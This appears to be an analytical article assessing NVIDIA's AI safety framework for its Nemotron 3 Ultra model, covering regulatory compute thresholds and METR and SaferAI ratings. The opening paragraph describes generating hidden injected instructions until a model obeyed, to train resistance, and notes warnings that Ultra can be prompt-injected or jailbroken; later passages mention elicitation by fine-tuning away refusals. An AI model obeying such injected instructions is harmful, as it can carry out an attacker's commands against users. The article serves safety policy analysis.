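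To train Ultra to resist prompt injection, NVIDIA had one model write hidden instructions and rewrite them until another model obeyed, and kept only the attacks that worked. It then trained a specialist version of Ultra to complete the user's task without carrying out the attacker's instruction, and used that version to teach the final model. This method is sensible because a program can check whether the model took the forbidden action. But the report's main results table has no safety benchmark, and NVIDIA still warns in the model card that Ultra is susceptible to prompt injection and jailbreaking. The company adds that, without other controls, an attack on an agent could let someone run their own code on the system.

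Ultra's training data also weakens some of the tests that the framework proposes. The card lists synthetic training material based on the training questions of TruthfulQA, GLUE, ARC and MBPP, all of which Simkin and colleagues suggest as possible ways to spot dangerous behaviour or unexpected abilities. Using training questions isn't the same as giving the model the test answers, but practice on similar questions could raise Ultra's scores without making it more truthful or safer, which would make those scores less useful as warnings.

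NVIDIA may have run other tests without publishing them, but under the framework, the risk evaluation results are supposed to go in the model card.

NVIDIA does not appear to have published a newer framework. The public copy is still dated August 2025 and still includes the statement that NVIDIA has no frontier models under development, even though Simkin and colleagues promised to review and update the framework regularly.

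### Which outside rules apply

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer with such a model and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. NVIDIA's revenue is far above $500 million, but Ultra's training compute is probably far below 10²⁶ operations.

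A common estimate of training compute is six times a model's active parameters times its training tokens. For Ultra, that gives 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. California's threshold is about 15 times as high, so Ultra almost certainly does not reach it, though Nemotron 4 conceivably could.

The EU's threshold is lower. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, and can use the safety chapter of the code of practice to show that it complies. Ultra's initial training used about two-thirds of the threshold amount. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, but these would have to add about half as much compute again for Ultra to exceed the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a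 model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

The code is voluntary, and NVIDIA was not on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. Providers of models below the threshold have lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B, an older and weaker model from 2024, probably exceeds the EU threshold. It used all of its 340 billion parameters for every token and trained on about 9 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This supports NVIDIA's argument that compute is a poor proxy for risk, since the model NVIDIA calls its most capable yet apparently falls below the threshold. The AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

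In a more direct commitment to the White House, NVIDIA and five other companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

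This agreement applies to NVIDIA by name, so the company cannot avoid it by arguing that it has no frontier model. NVIDIA may already meet the first requirement, because the framework describes separate risk-management teams with the power to intervene. The auditor would be new, because the framework does not require anyone outside the company to check an assessment, and its only example of an independent committee is NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee.

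## How did METR, SaferAI and others rate it?

METR and SaferAI have each compared NVIDIA's framework with the eleven others that developers have published, and it falls below the median in both comparisons. METR found five of the nine elements it looked for, and SaferAI gave it 16%, against a median of 18%. Both found that NVIDIA does not define a dangerous level of capability or explain how it would measure everything a model can do.

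### METR's checklist

In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR looks for nine elements that recur in company policies and quotes the passages where it finds them. One element, capability elicitation, is testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities, for example by retraining it not to refuse dangerous requests.

| Element | Policies with it, out of 12 | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
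| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | Yes |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | Yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | No |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | No |

METR does not total the results by company, but its table shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements, Amazon has eight, Magic seven and xAI six. NVIDIA ties with Naver on five, and only Cohere has fewer, with four. Four of NVIDIA's five elements are ones that nearly every company has.

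The table records only whether an element is present, so one sentence can earn as much credit as several pages. For weight security, METR quotes a single sentence, in which NVIDIA promises "rigorous security protocols" without describing them, while Amazon names the encryption standards it uses. NVIDIA also promises regular reviews but doesn't say how often, whereas OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon each promise a review at least once a year.

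The credit NVIDIA gets for halting development is the most generous. METR defines this element as a commitment to stop if a dangerous capability emerges before adequate safeguards are ready. NVIDIA mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without naming a capability or a standard for the safeguards. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, commits much more clearly to pausing further development of a model if it cannot reach the security level the model requires. Without this credit, NVIDIA would tie with Cohere for last place.

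METR's quotation on deployment safeguards understates what the framework covers. METR quotes a sentence about restricting fine-tuning, but NVIDIA also describes several kinds of guardrail in some detail.

METR calls its comparison "descriptive, not prescriptive" and did not intend the table as a ranking. It warns that it may have overlooked something or that a company may cover an element in a separate document. It notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise "domain-specific risks" rather than focusing only on catastrophes. That may explain some of the gaps, because a capability threshold is useful for a general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon but means little for software that helps a car recognise pedestrians.

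NVIDIA probably left out capability thresholds on purpose. Simkin and colleagues cite METR's 2024 comparison, and every policy in that edition had them.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI examined the same twelve companies' documents in far more detail, using 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI released the study in December 2025 and has since revised it.

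Each criterion gets a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one with important gaps. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two others then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

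The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts. Risk identification covers finding dangers, and risk analysis and evaluation covers deciding how much risk to accept and how to measure it. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Part | NVIDIA | Median | Highest | NVIDIA's rank out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 14% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 7th |
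| Risk analysis and evaluation | 11% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 10th |
| Risk treatment | 14% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 8th |
| Risk governance | 23% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 5th |
| **Overall** | **16%** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **Joint 8th, with xAI** |

### What NVIDIA did well

NVIDIA's strongest area was governance, where it scored about twice as high as Google DeepMind (11%). It received 75% for risk culture, the highest score of any company, because it plans to make risk part of engineers' daily work through training and discussion. It also received 75% each for its repository of hazards and its incident procedures, which include regular safety drills. No company scored higher than NVIDIA's 50% for having a central risk function, although Stelling and colleagues note that NVIDIA does not specify what its risk teams do.

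Some of these scores seem generous. NVIDIA received 50% for having people who can challenge management, based on its interviews with engineering teams. Those interviews don't give engineers any authority to oppose a launch, though they may well reveal problems.

Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies outside the leading AI companies may score highly because ambitious commitments are easier to publish when a company has no frontier models and faces less pressure to carry them out.

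They also praise NVIDIA's "sophisticated quantitative scoring framework" and commend the company for breaking severity into components and considering how easily people could detect a hazard. NVIDIA scored 50% on prioritizing severe and probable risks. Cohere, which used simple ratings from low to very high, scored 75% because it published its ratings for actual harms.

Their main complaint about the formula is that NVIDIA doesn't connect it to risk scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how a model could contribute to a disaster. NVIDIA received 0% for its method of developing scenarios. Without them, it is unclear how a team would decide that a hazard has a "medium" frequency or a "rapid" onset. xAI describes five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI's help, and Meta describes how an attacker could use AI to break into a well-protected company network. An engineer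 could use such an account to test which steps a model makes easier, then choose a score based on the results.

The praise for the severity score is too generous, because NVIDIA leaves out how many people a hazard would harm. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit of SaferAI's approach: their criteria test whether a company describes a process, so a badly designed process can still earn credit.

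### Where NVIDIA lost marks

**Risk tolerance.** NVIDIA scored 3% for defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it would accept. The company estimates the risk that remains after controls but sets no limit on it. In its worked example, the remaining risk is 5 out of 64, and Stelling and colleagues ask why 5 is acceptable. They point out that NVIDIA could easily choose a maximum score, but they would prefer a limit in concrete terms, such as a given chance of a certain number of deaths. A concrete limit would suit NVIDIA much better, since its formula can give a nuisance a higher score than a catastrophe. Other companies also did badly on this measure, with Meta scoring highest at 22%.

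NVIDIA received 10% for describing thresholds in words and 0% for giving them in numbers, because it sets no benchmark result that would require it to act.

**Pausing.** Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA 25% for its policy on halting development, based partly on the same sentence that earned it full credit from METR. They also counted NVIDIA's statement that it could withdraw or delete a model as a last resort. They wanted to know what would trigger either step and how NVIDIA would carry it out. The four best companies received only 50% in the study's main discussion of this criterion. OpenAI, for instance, promises to halt development at its highest capability threshold but does not address withdrawing a model already in use.

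NVIDIA received 25% for the range of risks it covers and only 10% for explaining what it left out. It leaves out both loss of control and the automation of AI research, in which models speed up the development of more powerful models.

No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. NVIDIA scored 10% because it acknowledges that human testers can find emerging risks that benchmarks miss. Its attack-testing program, garak, earned no credit here because its volunteers mainly collect new examples of known kinds of attack.

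**Capability elicitation.** NVIDIA scored 0% on whether it shows that its tests would match a determined attacker's efforts. It promises "comprehensive testing" and expert red teaming, but does not discuss fine-tuning a model before testing it or consider what attackers could do if they had the weights. OpenAI, which scored 90%, plans to test versions of its models that almost never refuse, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what it should do before releasing weights.

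**Safeguards.** NVIDIA received 50% for describing its security measures, such as isolating the storage of model weights and guarding against insiders, but 0% for showing that they would be strong enough. Its measures against misuse received 25% for detail, because NVIDIA names specific guardrails but does not match them to levels of risk.

Nine of the criteria cover whether outsiders look for unknown risks, review the company's risk models, check its tests and safeguards, or audit its work. NVIDIA scored 0% on all nine, as well as on internal audit and board oversight. These zeros are the most telling because independent checks are as useful for an ordinary product as for a frontier model.

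A few of the scores look too harsh. NVIDIA received 10% for telling the public about its risks because Stelling and colleagues say it does not make clear which key risks it manages. But the framework lists four frontier hazards, and they quote that list elsewhere. They gave G42, Meta, Amazon and Magic 50% for naming their risks and promising model documentation, both of which NVIDIA does. They also mention "partial credit" for NVIDIA's remarks on how often to run tests, but list the score as 0%. Correcting both scores would barely change the total, since raising the first from 10% to 50% would add less than a fifth of a percentage point.

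### How much the score means

NVIDIA scored 16% on a benchmark that is deliberately aspirational. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score only 51% even if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. NVIDIA's score is about a third of that, and the median company's is only slightly higher than NVIDIA's.

The two-point gap between NVIDIA and the median is too small to mean much. The scores depend on judgement, and some companies' scores differ by a few points between the study's tables. OpenAI's governance score, for example, is 35% in one table and 39% in another. NVIDIA's totals are the same in both. The larger gaps are more reliable, such as those separating NVIDIA from Anthropic and OpenAI, which each scored about twice as high.

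SaferAI judged only the frameworks and excluded model cards, research papers and internal practice, so NVIDIA may manage risk better or worse than its document suggests. A company can publish a commitment and then ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results.

SaferAI based its criteria on an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and three of that paper's authors also worked on the study. The choice of criteria and weights therefore reflects one group's view of good risk management. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%, and disclosed this in the study's footnotes. This is a good reason to be cautious about G42's score, but it makes little difference to NVIDIA's standing, because the median would still be 18% without G42.

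METR's comparison is a partial check on SaferAI's findings, because METR used different criteria. Both organisations found that NVIDIA's document lacks capability thresholds, an adequate account of elicitation and a schedule for evaluations. But they were reading the same document, so their agreement is not evidence of what NVIDIA does in practice.

Broader ratings of AI companies also consider evidence such as safety research and model cards, which can change the order considerably. SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. In its findings on safety frameworks and risk evaluations, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) discusses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai, but does not mention NVIDIA.

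The Future of Life Institute criticised xAI for setting numerical thresholds without specifying what safeguards would follow if a model crossed one. NVIDIA, by contrast, describes many safeguards but lacks numerical thresholds.

### The case for NVIDIA's approach

Simkin and colleagues defend letting teams choose their own controls as "adaptive risk management", which they prefer to "rigid, one-size-fits-all frameworks".

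There is a good case for this. Most of the frameworks that METR and SaferAI reviewed apply mainly to a developer's most capable models. NVIDIA had no frontier models when it wrote its document, so such a framework might not have affected any of its products. NVIDIA's own method already applies to medical models and warehouse robots, where even a modest model can do real harm. A process that engineers use every day may also work better in an emergency than one a company has never needed.

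Among the reviewers, Stelling and colleagues accept that vague or changing commitments can be reasonable if a framework is meant to help a company learn how to manage risk. They worry more about such commitments if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to them.

The reviewers' criteria may also be unfair to product-based frameworks, because a checklist drawn from policies about catastrophic risk will favour similar policies. NVIDIA and Cohere, the two companies METR singled out for their focus on domain-specific risks, both did poorly in each comparison.

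But this explains only part of NVIDIA's result. SaferAI took its criteria from established risk management, the same broad tradition NVIDIA draws on. That tradition also calls for a limit on acceptable risk and for independent audits, neither of which NVIDIA provides. NVIDIA could add both without giving up its product-based method.

Another objection is that experience with ordinary products is a poor guide to frontier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), frontier frameworks differ from traditional risk management because they must prepare for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". A company can learn from repeated small accidents with a warehouse robot, but it may not get that chance with a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

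NVIDIA also could have written a threshold without having a frontier model. METR describes how two other companies without frontier models handled this. Magic would introduce a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. G42 compares its models with other developers' models on public benchmarks for a dangerous ability. If its model scores lower than one that evaluators have already found to be below the threshold, G42 presumes its own is below it too. If these tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 investigates further.

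A rule like G42's would have suited Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA could have compared Ultra's score on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that its framework already recommends, with the score of a model that evaluators had found to be safely below a threshold. If Ultra had scored higher, the rule would have required deeper testing before NVIDIA published the weights, whether or not Ultra counted as a frontier model.
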